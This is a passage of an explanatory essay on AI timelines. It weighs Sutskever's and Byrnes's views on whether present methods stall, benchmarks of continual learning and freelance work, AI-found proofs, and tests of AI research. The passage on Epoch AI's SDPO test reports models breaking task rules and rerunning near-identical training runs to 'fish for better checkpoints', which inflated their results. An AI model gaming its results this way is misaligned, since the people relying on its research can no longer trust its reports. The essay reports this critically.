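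He gives another reason the last step should be short. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this also limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to develop understanding by itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. On this view, anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do such work, developers could add artificial neurons, speed it up and make copies. Researchers who got stuck could also consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood the overall design.

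Critics reply that a simple idea can still take years to develop. Researchers have spent years improving the core of a language model, although they can explain it in a few dozen pages. The first brain-like systems might also need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, in which case a company with a large data center would get useful results well before anyone with a single graphics card. Developers might combine early versions with language models, which would make progress more gradual. Critics also doubt that AlphaZero is a good precedent, because Go programs had spent many years improving through the range of human players before it appeared.

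Another objection comes from evolution. Natural selection keeps changes that help right away, so the brain's learning method probably developed through steps that were each useful, and engineers copying those steps should see partial successes. But engineers might not copy the parts in the order they evolved, just as someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

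Part of this dispute is about when to start counting. Byrnes agrees that it takes a lot of work to make a new method clearly relevant to AGI, but he counts that work as part of the earlier period, when few people are paying attention. His critics expect much of it to produce visible and useful systems. His estimate therefore implies that outsiders would have little warning of superintelligence, but not that it would arrive early.

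If one graphics card is enough, millions of people already own the necessary hardware, so it is puzzling that nobody has made the discovery. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, many years after people could have invented them, but he cites exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. The less hardware the method needs, the longer people have had the means to discover it, and the stronger the evidence that the idea is hard to find.

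The length of the transition affects the early end of a forecast most. An 80% interval of 5 to 20 years can come from adding a little over four years of development to a search that takes seven years on average. If development takes no time, the interval becomes about 1 to 16 years, and if it takes two years, Byrnes's upper limit, the interval is about 3 to 18. Someone who accepts his argument should take a human-like learner before 2030 more seriously, but can't rule out a wait into the 2040s.

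### What a first success tells rivals

Patel asked Sutskever whether the first company to release a human-like learner would show the others how to build one. Sutskever replied that the method would not be clear, but "it will be clear that something different is possible, and that is information." Rivals would then try to work out how it was done. Knowing that the search was worthwhile, they could move people and hardware from improving language models to looking for the new method.

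The ceramic superconductors show how much this can help. After the 1986 discovery, researchers rushed to test similar materials, and by 1988 the record temperature had risen to about 125 kelvin. But they had a published recipe to vary, while SSI's rivals might see only what its system could do. Reasoning models are a closer comparison. OpenAI released its first one in September 2024 without fully explaining its training, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a competitive model, R1. DeepSeek was working within the same paradigm and already had a strong language model to start from, so copying a completely new kind of learner could take longer.

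A public success would come too late to speed up the first human-like learner, though it would speed up the second. A partial success could speed up the first if it persuaded other companies to join the search before anyone had finished. A convincing demonstration on small systems might be enough, but SSI has released nothing that could have this effect. If Byrnes is right, there may be no such demonstration, because he expects developers to reach superintelligence while they are still testing the new method, before they offer it to the public.

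## Whether the present approach is stalling short of a human-like learner

Outsiders can't see SSI's research, but they can check Sutskever's forecast that everyone else's methods will stop short of a human-like learner. This is harder to refute than it sounds, because the stall he describes allows for higher test scores and enormous revenue.

Sutskever defines a human-like learner as one that picks up an unfamiliar job from little practice, still has the skill months later, and learns the next job faster because of it. Patel offered a rough standard when he guessed that people hired at SSI are "net productive" within six months. Sutskever would be wrong about the stall if a language model joined a company knowing nothing about its projects and became useful on the same schedule, without its developer preparing special training tasks for that job. This would hold whatever the model scored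 on exams. The tests of 2025 and 2026 are much shorter than six months, and each covers only part of Sutskever's definition.

### Work judged against a professional's

An exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it, has one correct answer, and resembles thousands of other questions that a developer can train on. If developers choose training tasks with the benchmarks in mind, as Sutskever suspects, exam scores will rise whether or not the models get better at learning. Paid work is harder to prepare for because it varies more and a client has to like the result.

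*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and trained human reviewers compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. The team had tried detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

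In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model in November 2026, or nearly a hundred projects. Its score table also shows that exam results track paid work only loosely. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, and FrontierCode 2.0 tests programming on real software projects.

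| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% | 32.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% | 42.8% |

GPT-6 Astra has the lowest exam score, more than eight points behind Fable 5.1, but it beats Fable 5.1 on both tests of work. The exam score rose by about an eighth from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while the share of acceptable freelance projects more than doubled.

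FrontierCode tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change written by an AI. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) chose this standard in *Introducing FrontierCode* because models could already write code that works. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the previous version, in which the agent gets a real project with one unsolved problem. Its solution has to pass hidden tests and satisfy a maintainer's checklist, which includes whether the change breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions. Picking up the conventions of an unfamiliar project requires a little of the quick learning Sutskever has in mind.

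These results are good evidence that present methods were still producing useful gains in late 2026. The size of the jump on the freelance projects is a little misleading, though, because the test gives no credit for work that is almost good enough. Mazeika and colleagues asked reviewers which of two AI versions came closer to success, and these comparisons showed newer models steadily improving even while clients would have rejected nearly everything. A score near zero could therefore miss a lot of progress, and some of the later rise came from models finally reaching a standard they had been approaching for some time.

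The freelance test is much weaker evidence about learning. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client, and every remaining project stands alone. A human freelancer's fifth job for the same client usually goes better than the first because they have learned what the client likes. An agent could score 100% on this test without being able to improve this way. Sutskever can accept the whole rise in scores and attribute it to broader training, as if his diligent student had practiced each of 23 trades for 10,000 hours.

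### Learning an unfamiliar game

Games with hidden rules come closer to testing the learning itself. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is nearly Sutskever's milestone. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the foundation's benchmark of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it.

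The score depends on how many moves the player makes compared with people. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the formula squares that ratio, so an AI that needs twice as many moves as the human standard gets a quarter of the credit. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. The score therefore directly measures sample efficiency, at least for experience gained during the game.

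ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public, who each had one attempt at a game. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts a game as solvable by people if at least two solved it, and reports that every game qualifies. In the 25 games with published results, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The human standard for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't make the standard easier to meet.

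When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.37%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% later that year. At its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games.

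This is the best evidence so far against the claim that models always need far more experience than people. A defender of Sutskever can still reply that developers could study the test's format once it was public and train on similar games. The Decoder considers this a plausible reason for an earlier jump by Claude Opus 5, which only tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5 on a private set of puzzle games. If that also explains Astra's result, the model learned each new game quickly because it had practiced learning games of that kind. People also bring years of play to the test, so prior practice doesn't make the result meaningless. But it leaves open whether Astra would learn an unfamiliar office job as easily, since few jobs have the fixed rules and clear endings of these games.

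Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to make prior knowledge less useful in *Learn2Play Bench* by inventing 20 text games whose rules a player couldn't guess. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion, but hard work doesn't. AI agents and 21 to 30 college students played each game several times. The table gives scores adjusted to a common scale. "Gain" is the average score in the last few attempts minus the average in the first few.

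| Player | Highest score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no record of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

On these games, the AI agents learned about as well as the top few students in a class of 25. The agents reached good scores sooner and improved more, but their highest score was slightly below the best student's. The students were better at changing strategy. After a disappointing attempt, the top three students achieved a personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents, which tended to settle for a strategy that partly worked.

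Li and colleagues also tested whether learning carried over when the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 then improved by only 2.2 points per attempt instead of 4.9. Some agents had remembered which position on a menu pleased the king and chose it again after the menu had changed. But Opus 5's gain per attempt fell only from 4.1 points to 3.5, and Qwen 3.8 Max's didn't fall at all. If poor carry-over came from a principle that all present models lack, one would expect all of them to do worse. The large differences suggest that ordinary improvements can fix at least this mild version of the problem, in which only surface details change.

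### Notes, long context and changes to the model

The last row of the table shows where the learning took place. Without a record of its earlier attempts, Opus 5 didn't improve at all, because playing had left the model itself exactly as it was. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), another benchmark, expresses the distinction in a formula, given here in words:

(new model, new notes) = U(old model, old notes, experience)

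U is the system's learning procedure, and "notes" are everything it keeps outside the model, such as saved instructions, summaries and records of past work. When an agent learns from notes alone, the model is the same on the left and the right. Training instead changes the model's internal numbers. Test-time training, for example, adjusts them using the material the model is working on, and SSI's rumored method would be of this kind. Such training is continual learning only if the adjustments last.

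Richard Sutton thinks a mind has to change in this way all the time. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent, so whatever the agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant revision. One obstacle is that training a network on something new can overwrite what it had learned before. Researchers described this "catastrophic" interference in 1989, but Sutton now calls it "totally curable." He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

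There is some evidence that training a model on feedback improves its performance more than keeping the feedback as notes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared the two on a small model that had to learn an expert's judgments from written comments, with another language model playing the expert. Keeping the comments in context closed about a third of the gap in performance, while training on them closed nearly all of it. Notes improved data efficiency more, by up to 50 times compared with up to 20 times for training. The experiment covered only two tasks, but human learning follows a similar pattern, in which written advice helps a beginner at once and practice takes them further.

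The two methods also work in sequence. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model first learned six text games from records kept in context, and the researchers then trained that experience into the model. Afterward it averaged 43.8 without the records, up from 18.5 and about level with Claude Opus 4.5 playing without experience. This shows that a model can absorb what it learned while doing a task, but not that it could keep doing so for years without losing older skills, or that learning the six games made it better at a seventh.

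People who expect present methods to suffice can argue that notes needn't work like human memory if they have the same practical effect. A company can read and correct one agent's notes and copy them to a thousand others, none of which it can do with an employee's memory. Models are also getting better at using notes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that in the card game *Slay the Spire*, a permanent notes file improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. And if developers train each new model on the accumulated notes, the notes need to last only until the next release.

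How much notes help depends heavily on how a system keeps them. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, it scored at most 62.7%. Bad notes can even do harm. In one of Li and colleagues' games, an agent failed to combine two ingredients and wrote itself a rule against trying many other combinations, one of which would have worked. For one of the models they tested, a complete record of past attempts worked better than every method that condensed them into lessons. But complete records soon become too long to use, so after six months in a job an agent would have to summarize.

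The harder question is whether notes can hold everything an experienced worker knows. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a written description, but much office knowledge is easier to write down, such as which supplier is unreliable or how the finance director likes a spreadsheet laid out. *Continual Learning Exam* tests this kind of knowledge. Professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments each, covering 89 jobs. In one sequence, the agent works for a team that uses an outdated processor design. It must find out which of the designers' later repairs matter, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the repairs, get security approval and write a notice for customers. Each assignment draws on earlier ones, and failing one ends the sequence. The models don't change during the test, but the agents can keep notes.

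The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences. These results look worse than they are because assignments the agent never reached count as failures. A system that passes three-quarters of the assignments it reaches would get very similar results, passing 46% of all assignments and finishing 24% of the sequences. The grading is also strict, since a single error on a checklist of about 27 items fails the whole assignment. The scores therefore don't measure how much the agent learned. If later assignments are harder, a steady pass rate could mean that experience was making up for the difficulty. Comparing these agents with others that had to start each assignment without their notes would help show whether it was.

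Another result from the same test gives Sutskever more support. When agents were told which broad category of the checklist they had failed and got a second try, the typical system's pass rate rose by only 5.3 percentage points. Good employees usually make better use of such a hint, but we can't know how much better without giving people the same assignments.

Notes already support fast learning over an hour or so of play, and agents can carry information through a handful of related assignments. Neither result covers the judgment that builds up over months and makes an experienced employee worth more than a new one, so Sutskever's claim has hardly been tested on that point.

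### Why the economy lagged behind the tests

Sutskever finds it confusing that models do so well on hard tests while their economic effect "seems to be dramatically behind." He takes this as a sign that something is wrong with how the models learn. Others would say that businesses take a long time to reorganize around a new technology, as American factories did with electricity. Genewein and colleagues mention a related view, that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology" whose effects are no larger than those of the internet and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

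The Remote Labor Index helps separate these explanations because it measures whether AI agents can complete projects acceptably, regardless of whether any business has adopted AI. A month before Sutskever's interview, the best agent could do acceptable work on one project in forty. That low success rate is enough to explain why the agent had little effect on freelancers, even if their clients were not slow to adopt AI.

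The average project in the index cost $633. Suppose a client tries an AI first and hires a professional only if the result is unacceptable. If the AI's successes are spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, the client saves an average of $16 per project at the 2025 success rate and $261 at the November 2026 rate, before paying for the AI and for someone to check its work. Sixteen dollars would pay for very little checking, but $261 leaves room for a careful review. A model can therefore improve for years with almost no economic effect and then become worth using within months. On this account, the lag in 2025 was partly due to the AI's unreliability, and most clients have had little time to respond since.

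If agents complete most such projects by 2028 and clients still hire as many freelancers as before, slow adoption will be the better explanation. For now, AI companies' own records are informative because these companies face the fewest obstacles to using their products. Naam's comparison of test scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures suggests that models find real work harder than the tests. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that AI can now have a large effect despite that difficulty.

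Sutskever told Patel that "very strong economic forces" will spread AI through the economy, though he granted that the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. An economic boom wouldn't refute him, because falling computing costs alone could automate a great deal of work, even if no model ever learned better than today's do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At a fourfold annual fall, work that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

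### What to watch for by 2028

The useful observations are those the two sides should predict differently. Exam scores, revenue and the share of self-contained projects that AI can complete will probably rise whichever side is right. A sudden slowdown in improvement would support Sutskever's view, but a shortage of chips could also cause one.

Tests that follow an agent from one job to the next should be more informative. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes such a test for AI research. An agent works through a series of machine-learning problems, and the researchers measure whether earlier problems change how it starts later ones, how it explores them, and how well it does in the end. A stronger version would run for months and give human newcomers the same work.

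If somebody discovers a new way for models to learn and uses it to build a human-like learner in 2028, Sutskever will have been right that an idea was missing but wrong that finding it would take at least five years. The right-hand column of the table therefore applies only to systems built by extending present methods.

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Would favor a stall | Would favor present methods |
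|---|---|---|
| An AI spends six months in an unfamiliar job | It is little better than in its first week, or improves only after its developer builds training tasks for that job | It improves about as fast as a new employee |
| The same AI moves to a related job | It needs as much practice as a system without the experience | It learns the second job faster |
| A colleague corrects a mistake | The mistake returns weeks later in a slightly different form | One or two corrections are usually enough |
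| Researchers publish a new kind of test | Models do badly until developers have trained on similar tasks | Models released before the test match people on their first attempts |
| Jobs get longer | Notes help less and less, and people pull ahead | Notes, or regular retraining on them, keep AI level with people |

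## Whether AI systems can find the missing idea

If language models stall but can help find the idea they lack, the stall need not delay a human-like learner for long. Most estimates of the wait are based on a history in which people did all the searching. Few people can do frontier AI research, and buying chips doesn't add to their number, but a company could double the number of AI systems doing research by buying more chips to run them on. More compute would then produce more ideas, so the date of a milestone that requires a new idea would depend on compute too.

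If AI systems do the work of the staff, ten times the research compute also supplies ten times the labor. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, this makes progress ten times as fast instead of 2.8 times. Hardware could then largely set the date, as the compute forecasters say, even if Sutskever is right that an idea is missing. But this applies to his missing principle only if AI can do conceptual research too.

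### What AI help would do to the wait

Suppose people working without AI have a 7% chance each year of finding the principle. The median wait is then about 10 years, well inside Sutskever's range. If AI triples the yearly chance to 21%, the median falls to about 3 years. The table shows some less simple cases.

| Effect of AI on the search | Median wait | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the chance stays at 7% a year | 9.6 years | 32 years |
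| Triples the yearly chance from now on | 2.9 years | 10 years |
| Triples it, but only after three years | 5.0 years | 12 years |
| Triples the speed of half the work | 6.2 years | 21 years |
| Even odds of tripling the chance now or having no effect | 5.0 years | 23 years |
| Makes the chance grow as fast as compute, 3.6-fold a year | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |

The fourth row might apply if AI sped up the thinking but not the experiments. If thinking is half the work, tripling its speed makes the whole search only 1.5 times as fast. The last row is an extreme case in which AI does all the searching and ideas never get harder to find. The wait is then short and quite predictable, like the wait for a trend to reach a given level.

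The tripling is an invented figure. The nearest thing to a measurement is the 1.7-fold speedup from AI that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's study of Anthropic. That speedup would cut the median to about 5.5 years, but it applies to improving language models, and AI may help much less in the search for a replacement. Sutskever may also have allowed for AI help in his estimate of 5 to 20 years, in which case shortening his range would count the help twice.

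### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The best evidence that AI can have ideas comes from mathematics. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make these equations produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even skeptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved such a problem.

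It is less clear how much of the insight came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the idea and the agents carried it out. That would still be remarkable, but it would be weaker evidence that AI can find a missing principle.

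Some later results do not depend on that dispute. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9%. Mathematicians would need about 16 years to settle 9% of a list of well-known conjectures at the historical rate. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, since the 372 include partial progress and many of the problems were probably easier than famous conjectures. Even so, it shows that AI can sharply raise the rate at which a field finds ideas.

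On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is easy to compute for large grids. The permanent has almost the same formula, with some minus signs changed to plus, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow calls the result, for now, the year's most important in computational complexity. Finding an argument that specialists had missed for so long is plainly more than routine work.

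However, all these problems came with exact statements. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry." Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. The mathematician Daniel Litt goes further than Ord in *The End of Mathematics* (2026), imagining a future in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics and yet mathematical progress stalls, though he stresses that this is not a prediction.

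Ord's objection also applies to AI because nobody has publicly stated Sutskever's problem as precisely as the Navier–Stokes problem. Sutskever may have done so privately, but the public version is roughly "make machines generalize as people do," and a proof checker can't verify whether a proposal achieves that.

### Experiments on a problem somebody else chose

Tests of AI research come closer to the search Sutskever has in mind. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research taste, namely how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. It used eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. The model under test decided what to try next, and a separate coding agent ran the experiment and reported back. Every model used the same coding agent, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on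 an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever ran out first.

They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, so it typically needed about 43% of the computing time to match that attempt. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above 1. Each run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. In the AI Futures Model, better research taste is one of the two ways AI speeds up AI research, so this result supports early dates for automated research.

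Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which kept doubling every 14.6 months. Recent models have mainly become much faster at reaching results that people can also reach. Finding a new principle of learning depends more on reaching results that nobody has reached, and the models are improving at that no faster than before.

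The problems were also chosen in advance. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals in political science with the published work of a leading scholar. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Inventing a method, or writing a paper

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. SDPO is a refinement rather than a new paradigm, but it changes how a model learns from experience, so this is one of the most relevant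 tests available.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% in a fair comparison, which used similar training times and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules. Sol also seems to have copied the useful part of its method from earlier ones. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that these repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints," or saved versions of the model being trained. The best of many checkpoints reflects chance as much as the method. A company using such research would have to pay people to check it, which would offset some of the time saved.

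Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test could no longer show whether they would invent the method. In that test, Claude Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments failed, although the idea was correct. The model didn't have enough of the "top-down belief" that Sutskever wants in a researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also saw agents give up early. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is receiving data unlike what it was built to handle. Claude had six days and $3,000 for its own running costs, plus GPU time for experiments, to produce a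 publishable answer to each. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help, although most of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on the engineering. Their opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets, took the failures at face value and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

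The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two papers are a very small sample. These limitations don't fully account for the results, because the AI reviewers had complained of many of the same faults. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol also failed in nearly the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues note a larger uncertainty about how much frontier progress needs open-ended research. Some progress comes from trying many small changes and keeping whatever raises a score.

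That kind of search can work without new concepts. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps, without internet access. Some agents did far better than others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the most successful techniques all resembled published ones.

### Why proofs were easier

The usual explanation, that proofs are easy to check and research results are not, is only partly right. Epoch AI's task also had a score that a program could calculate, and the models still failed. One difference is that a checker can determine whether a proof is valid, even one found by luck, while a score in machine learning doesn't reliably show whether a method is good. A useless method can win by chance, and a good one can lose because of a programming error or a badly chosen setting. An agent has to judge which of these has happened, and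 the agents in both studies often judged badly.

Failure also matters less in mathematics. OpenAI's model could fail on nine problems in ten and still be useful because anyone could discard the failures and keep the proofs. A search for learning methods could work the same way if small tests were reliable. If each test took 3,000 GPU-hours, a company with 100,000 GPUs could test 1,000 proposals in 30 hours. But if 1% of bad proposals looked good by chance, the company would have about ten false leads, and the tests might miss the right proposal if its advantage appeared only in larger runs. Someone would then have to judge which proposals to test at a much larger scale.

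Models could be trained to make that judgment if people could supply enough reliable examples of it. Anthropic tried to build a test of this judgment by asking experienced researchers which of two AI safety proposals was better. Even though it looked for cases on which people agree, it estimates that another researcher would match the test's answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirgis and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, because the AI reviewers in their study reliably turned down bad papers. An agent that learned to satisfy such a reviewer might improve quickly. But Kirgis and colleagues had no good AI-written paper to include, so they can't tell whether the reviewers would have recognized one.

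*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models propose what human researchers go on to do. It gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models often found the same broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This is weaker evidence against AI insight than it seems, because even a brilliant idea would count as a miss if it didn't appear in a 2026 paper.

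### Which kind of problem the missing principle is

A new learning principle would be easier to recognize than a new mathematical theory. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who explains mathematics on 3Blue1Brown, discuss how checking the worth of a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. But researchers can test a learning principle by building a small system and seeing whether it learns. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 and *Learn2Play Bench* score fast learning automatically, so an AI could run thousands of candidate principles through similar tests.

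But those tests no longer single out a new kind of learner, since prepared language models already do well on them. A new design might learn in a better way and still do worse than GPT-6 Astra on nearly everything. Researchers would have to compare it with a language model of the same size and training, then guess whether its advantage would grow. They would also have to wait months to find out whether it retains what it learns.

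At least for now, the search therefore looks more like the research Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested than like proving a theorem. The main reason to expect this to change is that the parts of the missing idea may already exist, but not yet have been combined. Patel reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Several groups already knew that attention, its central mechanism, helped models handle long sequences. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text and can keep trying, which suits them to combining such parts. If Byrnes is right that the clues are spread over 100,000 neuroscience papers, language models might be better placed than any person to connect them.

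The transformer example benefits from hindsight. Someone who knows which pieces mattered can ignore the others, but researchers in 2015 had many other promising mechanisms to choose from. Some agents had the right hypotheses and dropped them, which suggests that having the pieces is often not enough. But if the transformer was typical, getting from the pieces to the principle is the kind of work at which AI has improved fastest.

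### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

Patel shortened his AI timeline in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

Part of his evidence is how much work AI already does at the leading companies. The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agent use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Spending measures activity rather than discoveries, but Anthropic's figures are harder to dismiss.

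Patel's main reason comes from a comparison with mathematics. AI has not produced interesting new theories there, but he argues that this weakness hardly matters in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and an isolated proof may add little to it, whereas AI companies want models that work. By his account, deep learning has progressed with little new theory. A company would be delighted with hundreds of small findings that each made training slightly better, even if they were only comparable to minor conjectures in mathematics.

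This is a good argument for faster algorithmic progress but a weaker one for finding a new paradigm, which would be necessary if present models lack basic abilities to learn, as Patel still says. Anthropic made the same distinction in June 2026, when it said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts that models will be superhuman engineers in a few years and that experiments will become much easier, but he doesn't expect the resulting models to be "dramatically different in nature." He thinks easier engineering makes good ideas more valuable because they become the scarce part, which is close to what Sutskever said in 2025.

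The two positions were debated on November 27 in a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects the inefficient use of data that Sutskever criticizes to "melt away relatively quickly" after that. His forecast doesn't require him to identify the missing idea, because he expects the automated researchers to find it.

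Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He doubts that better AI researchers could keep making large gains from a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real data. That feedback loop could run through many orders of magnitude, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months, only if each gain made the next one easy enough. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect this and puts the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If Erdil is right, AI can still raise the chance of finding the missing idea, but experiments and data will limit by how much.

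Erdil has also moved toward earlier dates. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he objected that there was no trend one could literally extend to full automation, and Patel asked him why remote work would take another 30 years to automate. Shortly before that interview, in a discussion for Epoch AI, he said that his 2023 predictions had been too pessimistic about mathematics. Patel now extrapolates from mathematics, so Erdil's caution about AI research could turn out to be the same mistake. But the tests of invention give him better grounds for caution than he had in mathematics, at least until somebody repeats them with stronger models. Owen and Bye plan to rerun theirs, and Kirgis and colleagues plan a larger study with newer models.

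For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a store with tens of thousands of games. If one model could do that without special training for each game, much of what Sutskever says is missing would be only a year away, even on Erdil's slower forecast.
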